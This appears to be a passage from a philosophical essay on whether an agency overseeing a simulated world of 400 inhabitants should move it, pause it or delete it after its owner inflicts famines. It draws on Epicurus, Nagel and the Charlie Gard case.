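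Transferring the entire world to another machine keeps its society intact. Sending its inhabitants to whichever worlds had room for them would separate them like siblings placed with different families, and they would also lose their society. Moving the whole world still raises a philosophical problem, because moving a program usually means copying it and erasing the original. If the overseer paused the world first and restarted only the copy, nobody inside would notice. Someone who thinks a person survives wherever their memories and character continue would call this a move, but someone who thinks a copy is a new person would say that the 400 inhabitants had died and 400 new people had replaced them. The overseer can avoid the dispute by changing the passwords and leaving the program where it is, or by pausing it and carrying the machine to another building.

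A lock on the weather controls and a trained operator would therefore do the 400 inhabitants most of the good with little of the harm. Pausing the simulation gives the overseer time to arrange both. But if there is already a famine, the pause only postpones the hunger, and someone has to put grain in the storehouses before restarting the simulation.

### Can shutting a world down protect anyone?

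An overseer who finds no suitable operator might decide that the kindest option is to shut the simulation down permanently. The inhabitants would feel nothing, and the owner could never starve them again, but the shutdown would delete all of them, including those who would have survived another famine.

The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus would not have counted that as a loss to them. He argued that death is nothing to us because we never exist at the same time as it. But if painless death harmed nobody, a child-protection agency could protect a beaten girl by killing her in her sleep. The usual explanation of why this is wrong, defended by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, is that death deprives a person of the good things they would have had if they had lived. The 400 can live ordinary lives once the rain returns. Deleting them would take those lives away to spare them a harm that somebody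 could prevent by changing a setting.

An overseer who cannot change the setting can still stop the suffering by pausing the simulation instead of deleting it. Such cases may sometimes arise, perhaps because the software is too tangled to repair or because only the owner understands it. A paused inhabitant feels no more hunger than a deleted one, and an engineer might be able to repair her world in ten years' time. Compared with pausing, deletion only frees some disk space and guarantees that nobody will ever restart the program.

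That certainty would matter if a torturer were likely to steal the paused world. It might also matter if the inhabitants' minds were built so that every waking moment was agony and no repair was possible. In a parallel case in 2017, an English judge found that continuing treatment was not in the interests of Charlie Gard, a baby with a severe inherited disease, and allowed doctors to withdraw life support against his parents' wishes. So a body that acts only for a dependent person can sometimes decide to let that person die.

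But the judge was ruling on a baby whose condition doctors did not expect to improve, and he could not pause the baby's life while they looked for a cure. An overseer that can store a world safely will rarely face the same choice. It would need clear proof that the suffering was unavoidable and that safe storage was impossible. The case of the 400 falls far short of that standard, because their suffering comes from what their owner does to them rather than from how they are made.

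Most of the 400 are also competent adults, whereas Charlie Gard was a baby. If one of them learned the truth about her world and asked to die, her request might count for a great deal in decisions about her own life, but she could not consent for her neighbours.

An overseer's real motive for shutting down a world may be money, since the electricity to run it would be a noticeable expense for an agency with 20 inspectors. But the overseer could instead run the world more slowly, which would cut the daily cost without the inhabitants noticing, or pause it until funds arrived. It could also make the owner pay, as courts make absent parents pay child support.

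A policy of shutting down cruel worlds would discourage people from reporting them. Some mothers hide a partner's violence because they fear that an agency will take their children. A technician who cared about the 400 inhabitants would have a much stronger reason to keep quiet if his report were likely to end their lives. The owner could truthfully tell him that the famines were less dangerous to them than an intervention.

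Deletion can plausibly protect people only when it is used on backups. If the owner has kept a copy of the world from last spring, erasing it would stop him from starving another 400 people. Until somebody runs the copy, the people in it have had no experiences that the living 400 don't also remember. Someone who believes that each saved copy is already a separate person will object, but the overseer could satisfy them by confiscating the copy and locking it away instead.
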